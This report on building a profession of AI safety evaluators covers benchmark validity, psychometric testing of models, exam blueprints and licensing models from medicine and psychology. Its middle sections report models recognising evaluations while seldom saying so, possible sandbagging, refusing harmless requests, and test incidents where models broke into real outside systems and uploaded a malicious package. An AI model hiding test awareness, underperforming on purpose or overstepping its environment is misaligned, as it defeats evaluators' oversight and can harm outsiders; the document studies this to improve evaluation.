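Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. Publishers of intelligence tests spend years collecting evidence of it, and psychologists who did not help write a test can criticise it. An AI evaluator often writes the questions, decides how to score the answers, runs the test and interprets the results within a few weeks. If she has misunderstood the risk being tested, the mistake will affect every stage.

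Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often researchers check. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule, from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found:

- 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness";
- 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity;
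- 43.3% used at least some tasks that the researchers had written by hand;
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks;
- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

One example in the review involves mathematics problems from an exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on the problems may still fail with larger numbers, so a high score is weaker evidence of mathematical ability than it appears. Scores can also be too low, because a model that knows the answer can lose marks for getting the format wrong. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format.

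The review covered academic benchmarks, so it doesn't directly measure the quality of the private tests that specialist evaluators use. Those tests may be better because their authors concentrate on a few risks, or worse because academic authors have peer reviewers and rarely have to finish in four days. Either way, an evaluator has to judge for herself whether a test supports the conclusion she intends to sign, and many papers that introduce benchmarks don't include the evidence she needs.

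### Can models take human psychological tests?

Evaluators would save a great deal of work if they could give models existing psychological tests, which are short, based on theory and backed by decades of validation in people. Researchers have given models questionnaires on personality, morality and psychopathy, and developers have long published their models' scores on university entrance exams.

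Sühr and colleagues explain what can go wrong. Psychologists treat an answer to a personality question as partly a product of an underlying trait:

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

Here *X* is the answer, *ξ* is the person's level of the trait, and *λ* is how strongly the trait affects the answer. The baseline for the question is *α*, and *ε* is everything else that influences the answer. Psychologists estimate *α* and *λ* from the answers of many people. A score means the same thing in a second group only if members of both groups with the same level of the trait would answer in the same pattern, which is called measurement invariance. If this condition fails, the test still produces a score, but its meaning in the second group is unknown.

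A very simple model could score like an average person on a personality test. These tests word some questions in reverse, so that agreement counts towards the trait in some questions and against it in others. A model that gave the same answer every time would therefore score near the middle of the scale, as many people do.

Jung and colleagues gave 17 models established questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. Reversing the order of the answer options, which has little effect on people, changed many of the models' answers. In one of the worst cases, only 19% of answers stayed the same. They then gave the models practical tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighbourhoods to black and white house-hunters. The questionnaire scores didn't predict what the models did. On sexism and racism, models with less prejudiced scores tended to show more bias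 in the tasks.

One likely reason is that a blunt statement about women triggers the caution that developers train into models, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. More worryingly, the questionnaires had passed one of the usual validation checks, because models that scored high on sexism also tended to score high on racism, as people do.

Psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people, so the questions may be wrong for AI models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 questions about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers formed five scales, each with a reliability of at least 0.93. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing for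 the five qualities covered by the scales.

The average correlation between what the models reported about themselves and what human raters observed was 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Inconsistency among the raters can't explain this low figure, since it would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 or more. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40, but with only 25 models that could be chance. The problem seems to be asking models to describe themselves, regardless of who writes the questions.

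On the evidence so far, human tests of attitudes and personality do not work unchanged on models. Knowledge exams are a little different, because a model that answers a virology exam correctly has at least produced correct answers. A good mark also suggests that a student has some practical skill, because students who know the theory have usually spent time in a laboratory. That inference has no basis for a model, so an evaluator needs separate evidence that the model can give practical help.

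### When the model recognises the test

AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report by 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Evaluators can therefore no longer treat evaluation awareness as an occasional complication, although the model may not have judged correctly every time whether it was being evaluated, or then behaved differently.

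Asking a model whether it recognizes an evaluation, or reading what it writes, isn't enough to find out. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. The more recent Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, Help Net Security reports.

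Researchers can also look for evaluation awareness inside the model. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.3, a much weaker model. The classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones, and they correctly labelled current safety evaluations as tests. Anthropic used related tools on Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In a LessWrong essay, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not report how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. An evaluator needs this information to correct a result.

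Other professions have also had to detect deception. Psychologists who suspect that a client is faking memory loss can use a test with 50 questions and two possible answers to each. Someone with no memory of the material would guess about 25 correctly. Guessing would produce a score of 18 or lower only about 3% of the time, so such a score suggests that the client knew the answers and avoided them. Auditors count stock without warning. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and made the cars run more cleanly during them. Researchers found the higher emissions by measuring the exhaust on the road.

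Evaluators can adapt all of these methods, but each has a weakness with AI. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has acknowledged a model could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, either on human instructions or by its own choice. A capable model could sandbag with a believable score instead of one below chance. Surprise tests work only if they look like ordinary use. Observing real use means waiting until people have the model, which is too late to decide whether to release it.

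Even well-equipped evaluators can't always tell whether an AI system behaves well in general or only when it recognizes a test. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 after the incident with the fake accounts. XenoSpectrum reports that the two disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. A certifying body could hardly expect a candidate to settle a question those two teams disagree on, but it could fail her for reporting the improvement without mentioning that the models may have recognized the test.

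Experts also differ on how much this weakens evaluation as a whole. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where models believe nobody is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks to pursue a long-term goal. Selsam's warning may matter more for the next few models than for current ones. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that help people catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

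### The right answer rarely arrives

A doctor who sends home a patient with a heart attack may find out the next morning that she was wrong, when he returns. Over a career she learns which of her judgements to distrust, and her hospital can count her mistakes. Auditors get slower feedback because a fraud can stay hidden for years.

AI evaluators get very little feedback on whether their conclusions were right. If an evaluator concludes that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer adds safeguards, and nobody finds out whether she was right. If she concludes that it couldn't, a few years without an attack would be little evidence that she was right, because hardly anyone tries to make such weapons.

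Incidents sometimes provide a partial answer. In the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. That was a reasonable response to new evidence, but it doesn't show that the earlier estimate was a mistake, because unlikely events sometimes happen.

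Long experience is a weaker sign of competence in AI evaluation than in medicine, because an evaluator can spend ten years signing reports without discovering that she gives up on elicitation too early. A certifying body can't rely on her track record either, so it will need proficiency testing.

### What evaluators can borrow

Standardised administration is worth borrowing from psychological testing if evaluators treat it as a minimum. Every evaluator could give a model the same tools, token budget and number of attempts, and record the exact model version and prompts. They would report anything else they tried in a separate section. Readers could then compare models on the standard part and still see what a determined tester achieved.

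AI evaluators can easily adopt psychologists' practice of reporting a margin of error with a score, as long as they don't confuse precision with validity. For example, an evaluator could report a narrow range for a model's score on a written biology test and still say that the test gives only weak evidence about work in a laboratory. The auditor's "reasonable assurance" is harder to adopt because it depends on agreed standards for how much checking is enough, which AI evaluation lacks.

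Psychologists also have to choose a test that suits the client and the question, and be able to defend the choice. For an AI evaluator, this might mean rejecting a well-known benchmark because the developer could have trained the system on it, or turning down a job because no available test can answer the client's question in the time allowed.

Forensic science is the most useful field for learning about examiner bias. In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer who had nothing to do with them. After seeing Mayfield's clear print, the examiners thought they saw some of its features in the blurred one from the bombings. One safeguard is to have examiners record what they see in the crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's. Another is to withhold the details of the case from them.

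An AI evaluator who has read that the last version of a model was safe may stop after three failed attempts, but make thirty with a model she distrusts. She can guard against this by fixing the number of attempts and the scoring rules before the first run. A colleague can then score the transcripts without being told which model produced them, although experienced readers may recognise a model from its style.

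A second scorer is also useful because experts disagree more than they expect. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites evidence that differences in examiners' strictness changed about one result in 25 in a British clinical examination for doctors. In computing, 28 graders who shared a marking guide hardly agreed at all.

Evaluators increasingly have AI models do the scoring, which is cheaper than using people but has its own biases. Contreras found that AI judges' ratings of wordiness followed the word count much more closely (a correlation of 0.87) than people's ratings did (0.44). The AI judges' ratings of responsiveness also matched the models' descriptions of themselves far more closely than people's ratings did. Several AI judges may share a bias, so agreement among them does not rule it out. An evaluator who relies on AI judges should have people score a sample of the same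 transcripts blind, and report how often the people and the AI judges disagreed.

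## Working out which competences to test

An examination for AI evaluators could cover subjects as different as virology and contract law, but candidates can sit for only a day or two. Certifying bodies in other fields choose the content through a job analysis, a systematic study of what practitioners do. They use the analysis to write a blueprint, a table that sets each competence's share of the examination and the kind of task used to test it.

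### From a list of tasks to a blueprint

A certifying body has to say what the credential is for before it studies the job. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, give the example of the American architects' examination, which covers the parts of the job that affect health, safety and welfare. An architect can pass it without being able to design attractive buildings. An evaluator's certificate might state that the holder can lead a safety test of a general-purpose AI model, run the test without endangering anyone and report only what the results support.

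A panel of practitioners then lists the tasks that make up the job. Each task should be something a colleague could observe. "Understands elicitation" is too vague, while "decides how many attempts to allow before recording a failure" is specific enough. The panel can identify these tasks by interviewing evaluators, watching them work, and reading their logs and training materials.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides an AI audit into three steps: developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging the evidence. It applies these steps to a developer's governance, security and models, and splits work on models into benchmarks, adversarial tests and studies of wider impact. A panel of AI evaluators could start from the 15 combinations of these three steps and five areas, write a few tasks for each, and drop those outside the credential's purpose. For a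 tester of models, those would probably include most of governance.

Next, the certifying body surveys practitioners about how often they do each task and how much harm would follow if someone did it badly. It needs both answers because a rare task can still be critical. A pilot may never lose an engine, for example, but she must be able to handle it if she does. Analysts average the answers, combine the two ratings and group the tasks into competences. Each competence's share of the total rating becomes its share of the examination.

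The National Commission for Certifying Agencies' *Standards for the Accreditation of Certification Programs* (2014) require American certification programmes seeking accreditation to carry out a job analysis, publish a summary and use the results to weight the sections of their examinations. The survey for the analysis should reach people in different workplaces, regions and areas of practice, and analysts may give extra weight to groups with low response rates. The standards prescribe no formula for combining the survey ratings. They call for most members of an expert panel to hold the certificate already, which is impossible in a new profession. The first panel of AI evaluators would therefore have to use the exception for people with other qualifications, such as supervisors, academics and regulators.

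Margolis and colleagues warn that a list of separate tasks can leave out the reasoning that connects them. This matters a great deal in AI evaluation, because an evaluator could carry out every step correctly and still sign off on a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results. Some analysts therefore start with the problems practitioners have to solve and the settings where they work. In medicine, they might draw up a grid with emergency departments and clinics on one side, and medical knowledge and communication on the other.

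AI evaluators might work in settings such as a five-day test with a limited number of queries, four months working inside a developer, or an investigation after an incident. The same competence calls for different skills in each setting. For example, an evaluator with limited queries has to ration her attempts, while one inside a developer has to know which records to ask for.

### Why the examination has to follow the job

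Three American associations for education, psychology and measurement jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The Standards are professional guidance, not law, but accreditors and courts may use them to judge a credential. Melconian explains in *AI and the Future of Testing Standards* (2026) that, under the Standards, a certifying body should define and justify what its examination covers, typically through a job analysis. Melconian runs a company that sells assessment technology, but Margolis and colleagues describe the guidance similarly.

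The main reason to analyse the job before writing the exam is validity. A university lecturer can set questions on whatever she taught, but a certificate is meant to show how someone will perform at work. Exam marks are evidence of that only if the questions are a fair sample of the work. Examiners who skip the analysis tend to write questions about what they know best. In AI evaluation, candidates might earn marks for knowing the software that the first examiners use.

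A job analysis also protects candidates from requirements that have little to do with public safety. European guilds controlled entry to a trade partly to control the trade, and critics say modern credentials do something similar. A Utah board ordered someone who offered African hair braiding to stop working without a cosmetology licence. The braider sued, and in 2012 a court found that the board's interest in protecting the public did not extend to hair braiding. A certifying body for AI evaluators could face the same challenge if it failed an excellent tester for not knowing the clauses of a management standard.

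### What practitioners say evaluators need

Nobody appears to have published a full job analysis of AI safety evaluators. The interviews that Groves and colleagues conducted for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, between November 2024 and February 2025, are among the closest substitutes. Their 15 interviewees broadly agreed on three areas of knowledge:

- technical knowledge, especially data science and statistics;
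- law and policy, including the ability to turn a legal requirement into a technical specification;
- risk management, including knowing when advice to a client would compromise an auditor's independence.

The interviewees agreed less when they described the work itself. They named a wide range of methods and disciplines, and disagreed about how to apply the three areas and how much of each an evaluator needs. Some with a background in finance wanted to reserve "audit" for a precisely defined procedure, while others used it as a convenient word that clients understand. Several thought that testing the most capable models would need different practices and specialist knowledge. One said that methods for evaluating autonomous AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

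Interviewees also doubted that anyone could master all three areas, and they preferred a team of specialists to generalists with shallow knowledge of everything. But a lawyer and an engineer can work together only if each can explain a problem in terms the other understands, so Groves and colleagues count translation between disciplines as a competence too.

They therefore recommend modular certification. One interviewee suggested separate tracks for technical testing, risk management and legal evaluation. This would follow the practice in privacy work, where people often start with a general certificate and add one in a field such as healthcare. A specialist in eliciting dangerous abilities from AI would not have to take an examination in corporate risk management, and a lawyer's certificate would not imply that she can test a model. Clients might ignore the track and see only the word "certified",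 so the title would have to name the track.

Fifteen interviews can show which competences belong on a list but not how much weight to give each. The interviewees also came from across AI assurance, and many worked more on audits and standards than on testing frontier models, so legal knowledge probably ranks higher in their answers than it would in a survey of people who do work like SecureBio's.

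According to the UK government, the Alan Turing Institute's research on AI auditors found that every audit role requires knowledge of risks and how to reduce them, of legal and ethical compliance, and of the sector in question. Auditors must also be able to judge an AI system's wider effects on society. Existing British occupational standards contain the skills that the research identified, but they don't mention AI audit or specify which combination of skills an auditor needs. A job analysis could identify that combination.

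Britain's consortium on AI assurance is drafting a competence framework that builds on the Turing research. techUK's *One year on*, which announced a September 2026 meeting, invited practitioners to test the draft against their own experience and noted that the sector still had no agreed framework. The consortium could borrow from SFIA, an international digital skills framework that treats AI governance and assurance as responsibilities spread across many roles. A speaker quoted in ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* recommended SFIA because industry leads it and updates it regularly.

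Kalkar and colleagues' longer list for evaluation teams includes adversarial testing, risk and impact analysis, data science, controlled or simulated experiments, interviewing, knowledge of the setting where people will use the system, and communicating findings. Interviewing matters because an evaluator working inside a developer has to question staff who know more than she does and may not want to share what they know. The list covers ordinary products as well as frontier models. To test whether an AI tool works for disabled people, for instance, a team might include disabled testers and try the tool in their homes.

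### Keeping a test from harming outsiders

The three areas from the interviews and the longer list from Kalkar and colleagues both omit running a test safely. A few years ago that would have been reasonable, because a model that only answers questions can do little damage during a test. Evaluators now give models tools, let them work unsupervised for hours, and ask them to break into computers.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings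 were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. AISI's test with the fake accounts was a separate case.

A competent evaluator could have reduced the risk at several points. Before the first run, she can try to reach the internet from inside the test environment instead of trusting a diagram that shows no connection. She can check that the invented targets don't share names or addresses with real organisations. During the test, she can watch the network traffic and stop the run if anything leaves the environment. If something gets out, she has to preserve the records and warn whoever it reached. She should be wary of telling a model that everything around it is simulated, since that removes one of its reasons to be careful.

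Large institutes may have security engineers build much of the test environment. At a non-profit with 30 staff, the person who writes the test may also set up the machines. Even where specialists build the environment, someone on the evaluation team usually decides when to start and stop a run.

Examiners need to mark safe operation separately from elicitation because the two conflict. An evaluator who wants to see everything a model can do will give it more tools, more time and fewer restrictions, and each of these makes an accident worse. If one mark covered both skills, a candidate who was excellent at elicitation but reckless about safety could pass.

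### A worked blueprint

Suppose a certifying body wants to examine people who test frontier models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Its panel groups their tasks into seven competences.

| Competence | A task from the list | What a mistake could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Describe who might misuse the model and what help they would need | The team tests for an unlikely danger and misses a likely one |
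| Test design | Choose tasks whose results bear on that danger | A test of memory passes for a test of practical help |
| Elicitation | Decide which tools to give the model and when to stop trying | A dangerous model looks weak |
| Statistics | Calculate how many clean runs would rule out a given rate of misbehaviour | Ten clean runs pass for proof of safety |
| Safe test operation | Confirm that the test environment has no route to the internet | The model attacks a real company |
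| Interpretation and reporting | State which conclusions the evidence supports | The developer relies on a claim that nobody tested |
| Ethics | Disclose a financial interest, or refuse to remove a finding | Readers trust a biased report |

The body then asks evaluators to rate every task from 1 to 5 for frequency and for harm. For frequency, 1 means less than once a year and 5 means almost every day. For harm, 1 means a mistake would waste some time and 5 means it could injure people or put a dangerous model on the market. The ratings below are fictional averages for the tasks in each competence. Each competence's weight is its frequency multiplied by its harm, divided by the sum of these products for all seven competences.

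| Competence | Frequency | Harm | Frequency × harm | Weight | Main kind of examination task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | 2.5 | 4.2 | 10.5 | 11% | Write a short plan for an unfamiliar system |
| Test design | 3.4 | 4.2 | 14.3 | 16% | Find and repair the flaws in a test |
| Elicitation | 4.4 | 3.9 | 17.2 | 19% | Work on a model whose ability the examiners know |
| Statistics | 4.0 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 13% | Analyse the results of repeated runs |
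| Safe test operation | 3.2 | 4.7 | 15.0 | 16% | Find faults planted in a test environment |
| Interpretation and reporting | 3.5 | 4.6 | 16.1 | 18% | Write conclusions from incomplete evidence |
| Ethics | 1.6 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 7% | Respond to a conflict of interest |
| Total | | | 92.0 | 100% | |

Elicitation scores 4.4 × 3.9 = 17.2, which is about 19% of 92.0. The analysts average the task ratings because adding them up would let the panel inflate a competence's score by splitting one task into two.

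The weights depend on the formula almost as much as on the ratings. If the body ignored frequency and used harm alone, ethics would rise from 7% to 15% and elicitation would fall from 19% to 13%. Multiplying harm by frequency gives more weight to the skills an evaluator uses every week, which is sensible for most of the examination. But a candidate with no grasp of either ethics or safe operation would lose only 23% of the marks, and could still pass if the pass mark were 70%. The body should therefore require a minimum score in each of those two competences, whatever their weights.

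Law doesn't have its own row because the blueprint is for a technical track. Candidates would still need to know some law for particular tasks, such as judging when a cybersecurity test becomes unauthorised access to someone else's computer. Virology and other specialist subjects are also left out because they suit endorsements better than a general examination.

### Is the job too unsettled to analyse?

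Critics of this approach can cite the interviews. If practitioners disagree about their methods, and the methods for testing agents barely overlap with those for testing chatbots, a survey may describe a job that no longer exists by the time the first candidate sits the examination. Margolis and colleagues say a proper analysis takes considerable resources and suggest repeating it every seven to ten years, so a blueprint written before ChatGPT's release could still be in use.

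The National Commission for Certifying Agencies suggests repeating the job analysis generally every five years, and every one to three years for fast-changing work, with regular checks in between. A programme may skip the survey of practitioners if it can justify relying on other evidence. A new body could therefore start with interviews and observation, and survey evaluators once there are enough of them for the results to be meaningful.

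How the panel words a competence also affects how long it stays current. One that requires skill with a particular testing program will soon be out of date. A competence such as "decides when to stop trying to elicit an ability" applied to chatbots in 2023 and applies to agents now, although the candidate has to do different things. In medicine, examiners handle many changes by replacing questions and keeping the exam blueprint. For example, when guidelines on hormone replacement therapy changed in the early 2000s, the American medical licensing programme reviewed its questions on it.

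Sometimes the blueprint itself has to change. Suppose the survey had taken place before the July disclosures and evaluators had rated the harm from mistakes in safe test operation at 2.5 instead of 4.7. That competence's weight would have been 9% instead of 16%. Correcting the rating would have moved every other weight by less than two percentage points, so the body could have updated the blueprint without starting again. Practitioners can underrate a danger they haven't yet seen, so the panel should read incident reports alongside the survey.

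The small size of the profession is a harder problem to fix. If 30 evaluators answer and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on each average is nearly 0.4. An error of that size in elicitation's harm rating alone could shift elicitation's weight by about one and a half percentage points. The body shouldn't treat the difference between 18% and 19% as meaningful, but it can safely conclude that elicitation deserves more time than ethics.

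Those 30 people may also think alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite research suggesting that evaluators and developers' staff often belong to similar schools of thought about AI risk. A survey would record their shared habits, including bad ones. If most evaluators work through a capped connection for a few days, they will report rarely examining training records, and the analysis will give that skill little weight just as embedded evaluators begin to need it. The body can publish separate ratings from respondents in governments, non-profits, consultancies and developers, and ask outside experts about the differences. It can also depart from the survey results if it documents why.

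All of these problems would remain without a job analysis. Someone would still have to decide how many questions to ask about statistics and how many about safe operation, and candidates would have no way to challenge the reasoning.

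## Setting entry requirements: how medicine and psychology admit people to practice

A blueprint sets out what an examination covers, but a certifying body must also decide who may take it and what else certification requires. American doctors and psychologists need a degree, a period of supervised work and a pass in an examination, because each provides evidence that the others can't. AI evaluators have no standard degree or organised period of training, so a certifying body will have to get that evidence in other ways.

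### Becoming a doctor in the United States

Most future American doctors spend four years at college and four more at medical school, where they earn an MD or a DO (the osteopathic degree, which leads to the same licence). Every state requires one of these degrees, according to *About Physician Licensure* from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the state bodies that license doctors. Two outside accreditors check the schools, one for each degree. The degree is meant to give doctors broad training. A future psychiatrist still studies the heart, and may one day have to recognise that a heart condition is causing what look like a patient's panic attacks.

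Students also take the United States Medical Licensing Examination, or USMLE, in three stages called Steps. USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026) gives the current format. Step 1 covers the basic sciences, with about 280 multiple-choice questions over eight hours. Step 2 covers clinical knowledge, with about 316 questions over nine hours. Step 3 takes two days and adds 13 or 14 simulated cases, in which candidates manage a patient on a computer. A candidate who passes every Step on the first attempt spends roughly 33 hours in the test centre.

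The examination gives state boards a common minimum standard that graduates of strong and weak schools alike must meet. Only students and graduates of recognised medical schools may sit it, so it can't replace medical school. A student whose school dismisses her loses eligibility, even while she appeals. Anyone who fails the same Step of the examination four times can't apply for any Step again.

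Judgement is harder to test in an examination. After medical school, doctors enter a residency, several years of full-time, supervised work in hospitals and clinics. The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS, 2025) lists three years for internal medicine, and the longest programmes take about seven. A resident makes decisions about real patients' care while someone more experienced can still stop her. Her supervisors see how she behaves when she is tired, when test results conflict and when she doesn't know the answer.

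Doctors can get a licence before they finish residency. Every state requires at least one year of it, and some require two or three. The state board then confirms the applicant's degree, training and examination results, and checks a national database for disciplinary action against her. It also asks about her health, malpractice settlements and criminal convictions. The route from the start of college to the end of residency takes 11 to 15 years.

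### What the licence permits and what board certification adds

An American medical licence covers all of medicine, so a licensed doctor may legally treat skin diseases or deliver babies without having specialised in either. Hospitals give patients some protection because they decide who may work there and usually expect more than a licence. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) gives hospitals' expectations as a main reason why most American doctors obtain certification in a specialty, although no state requires it for a licence.

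Separate specialty boards certify doctors under rules they share through the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS). The latest version, ABMS's *Standards for Initial Certification* (2026), takes effect in 2028. Candidates normally need to have completed an accredited residency, and must pass at least one final assessment of their knowledge, judgement and skills in the specialty. The board also checks every medical licence they have held. According to ABMS's *Requirements for Board Certification*, the head of the residency programme or its teaching staff must vouch for each candidate in writing.

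Each board sets doctors a deadline for certification, between three and seven years after the end of training, because a residency completed long ago is weaker evidence of what a doctor can do now. A board may let doctors who miss the deadline regain eligibility.

### Becoming a psychologist

Psychologists follow a similar route, but the rules vary more from place to place. ASPPB (2024), the association of psychology licensing boards, surveyed 58 American and Canadian jurisdictions and found that 52 require a doctorate and the other six accept a master's degree. All but one require the Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology (EPPP). Internships are compulsory in 72% of jurisdictions and postdoctoral experience in 63%.

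California requires psychologists to complete 3,000 hours of supervised work (about 18 months full time), at least half of it after the doctorate, according to the California Board of Psychology's *How to apply for licensure as a psychologist*. Candidates need the doctorate and 1,500 of those hours before they can take the Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology (EPPP). They then take a separate exam in California law and ethics. Georgia requires 1,500 supervised hours and Florida 4,000. Differences this large suggest that the totals are based more on custom than on evidence of how long the work takes to learn.

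Supervision also needs a definition, or a supervisor could sign the form without having seen much of the trainee's work. The New York State Education Department's *Instructions for Form 4* require at least two hours of supervision a week for full-time work. One of those hours must be a face-to-face discussion of the services the trainee provided.

Boards disagree about whether experience can replace a doctorate. The Arizona Board of Psychologist Examiners' *Minimum Requirements* exclude anyone without a suitable doctorate, regardless of experience. Nova Scotia accepts a master's degree but requires 6,000 supervised hours from those candidates, compared with 1,500 from candidates with a doctorate.

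The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB) owns the Examination for Professional Practice in Psychology (EPPP), but each licensing board decides who may take it. ASPPB dropped its plan to require a separate skills exam, and its *Updates on the EPPP’s Accessibility, Eligibility, and Cost for 2028* announces a new version of the EPPP for late 2027 that will test knowledge and skills together.

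### Why several bodies share control

British doctors deal with fewer organisations. The General Medical Council (GMC) approves university medical degrees, and students graduating since 2024 have had to pass a national licensing assessment as part of the degree, according to the Medical Schools Council's *Postgraduate foundation training and beyond*. The GMC then gives them provisional registration. According to the GMC's *What is provisional registration?*, this lets them work only in approved training posts, normally for no more than three years and 30 days. They can apply for full registration once the medical school or the local training body signs off the first year of this training.

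The GMC also keeps the specialist register. According to *Portfolio Pathway*, from the JCST, the committee that oversees surgical training, doctors must be on the register before they take up a consultant post in the National Health Service. British consultants therefore need a recognition that is voluntary for American specialists.

| Decision | US medicine | US psychology | UK medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
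| Which degrees count | Two accreditors of medical schools | Each state board, often relying on professional accreditors | GMC |
| Who passes the examination | FSMB and the National Board of Medical Examiners, which own the USMLE | ASPPB recommends a pass mark; each state board sets its own | Medical schools, as part of the degree |
| Whether supervised work was good enough | Residency programmes, which have their own accreditor | Supervisors, under each state board's rules | Medical school or local training body, for the first year |
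| Who may practise | State medical board | State psychology board | GMC |
| Who is a specialist | Specialty boards; voluntary | Specialty boards; voluntary | GMC; compulsory for consultants |

American medicine divides these decisions partly to limit conflicts of interest. A medical school wants its students to graduate, so it is a poor judge of whether its own degree is too easy. A national examination lets state boards compare that school's graduates with those of other schools.

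The other reason is that different groups hold the expertise and the legal power. Several hundred volunteers write and review questions for the USMLE, and at least two committees examine each question. A small state could hardly do that alone. But state boards, unlike the volunteers, can stop someone from practising. Specialty boards also depend on state boards, and generally let them investigate complaints first.

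The separation is incomplete because FSMB represents the state boards and also co-owns the examination they rely on. Britain's arrangement is simpler for applicants but gives other bodies fewer chances to catch a mistake by the GMC. AI evaluation has too few people to staff five separate bodies, but a certifying body can still ensure that whoever trains or employs a candidate doesn't also decide whether she passes.

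### Replacing the missing degree and residency

No university degree prepares people for the whole of an AI evaluator's job. A doctorate in machine learning includes little practice in writing conclusions for a regulator, and a doctorate in virology includes no practice in eliciting a model's abilities. A certifying body that required either degree would exclude good evaluators without ensuring the breadth of training that a medical degree provides.

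AI safety evaluation may also be too young for fixed entry rules. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, interviewed experts in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. Its report, *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), says that certification was consistently among the last parts of a field's governance to mature, after standards and techniques. The Centre still advised discussing certification early, so that a scheme could develop alongside the standards.

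A certifying body has three practical substitutes: a portfolio of past evaluations, a set of supervised ones, and an examination that anyone may sit.

#### A portfolio of past evaluations

British medicine has a portfolio route for specialists who haven't completed an approved training programme. The General Medical Council's (GMC) *Portfolio pathway application* gives doctors 24 months to assemble their evidence after they open an application. The GMC then takes six to 12 months to process the application. Next, a royal college, the professional body for the specialty, takes up to three more months to evaluate it and make a recommendation, and the GMC decides. For one version of the route, the GMC's *Evidence required* asks applicants to keep to about 1,000 pages.

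In 2024 the GMC granted 839 of 1,255 specialist applications, or 67%, according to the quarterly figures in its *Specialist/GP Registration via Portfolio pathway completed 2024* (2025). The success rate varied by specialty, from 91% in clinical radiology to 44% in general surgery. Radiologists may find it easier to document their work, because every scan leaves a record. The GMC advises caution with the pass rates in its *Doctors’ specialist applications and certificates*, because the outcome depends on each applicant's experience, evidence and referees.

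Like radiologists, AI evaluators leave records of their work that an assessor can review. The transcripts, code, scoring rules and report let the assessor check whether a candidate stopped probing the model too early or claimed more than the evidence supported. Assessing a portfolio of this work also suits people who learned the job before any course existed.

Confidentiality is the biggest obstacle. Much of the best evidence belongs to developers, who may not let a candidate show it to anyone. Evaluators at organisations that publish their work would then have an advantage over equally good evaluators under strict contracts. The certifying body could send an assessor to read the material at the employer's office, or let the candidate repeat the disputed part of her work on a public model.

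Assessors also have to establish who did what, because a report by six people doesn't show which of them noticed that the model was cheating. The GMC's *Portfolio pathway* policy requires at least three structured references and expects referees to have worked directly with the applicant. An AI evaluator's referees could each describe a decision she made and what happened next. Assessors should question her about those decisions in person, particularly now that an AI model can write a convincing account of work she never did.

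Candidates will submit their best work if they can choose what to submit. A certifying body could ask for at least one evaluation that went wrong, or one where the evidence didn't support the conclusion the client wanted.

The body should also say what the portfolio has to prove. Until November 2023, British applicants had to show that their training was equivalent to the approved programme. The law now requires them to show that they have the knowledge, skills and experience a specialist needs. This test suits AI evaluators better because they have no approved programme. Candidates could match their evidence to the competences in the blueprint. Public health specialists in Britain already do something similar, since UKPHR's *Applicant portfolio guidance* (2025) separates "know how" competences from "show how" ones.

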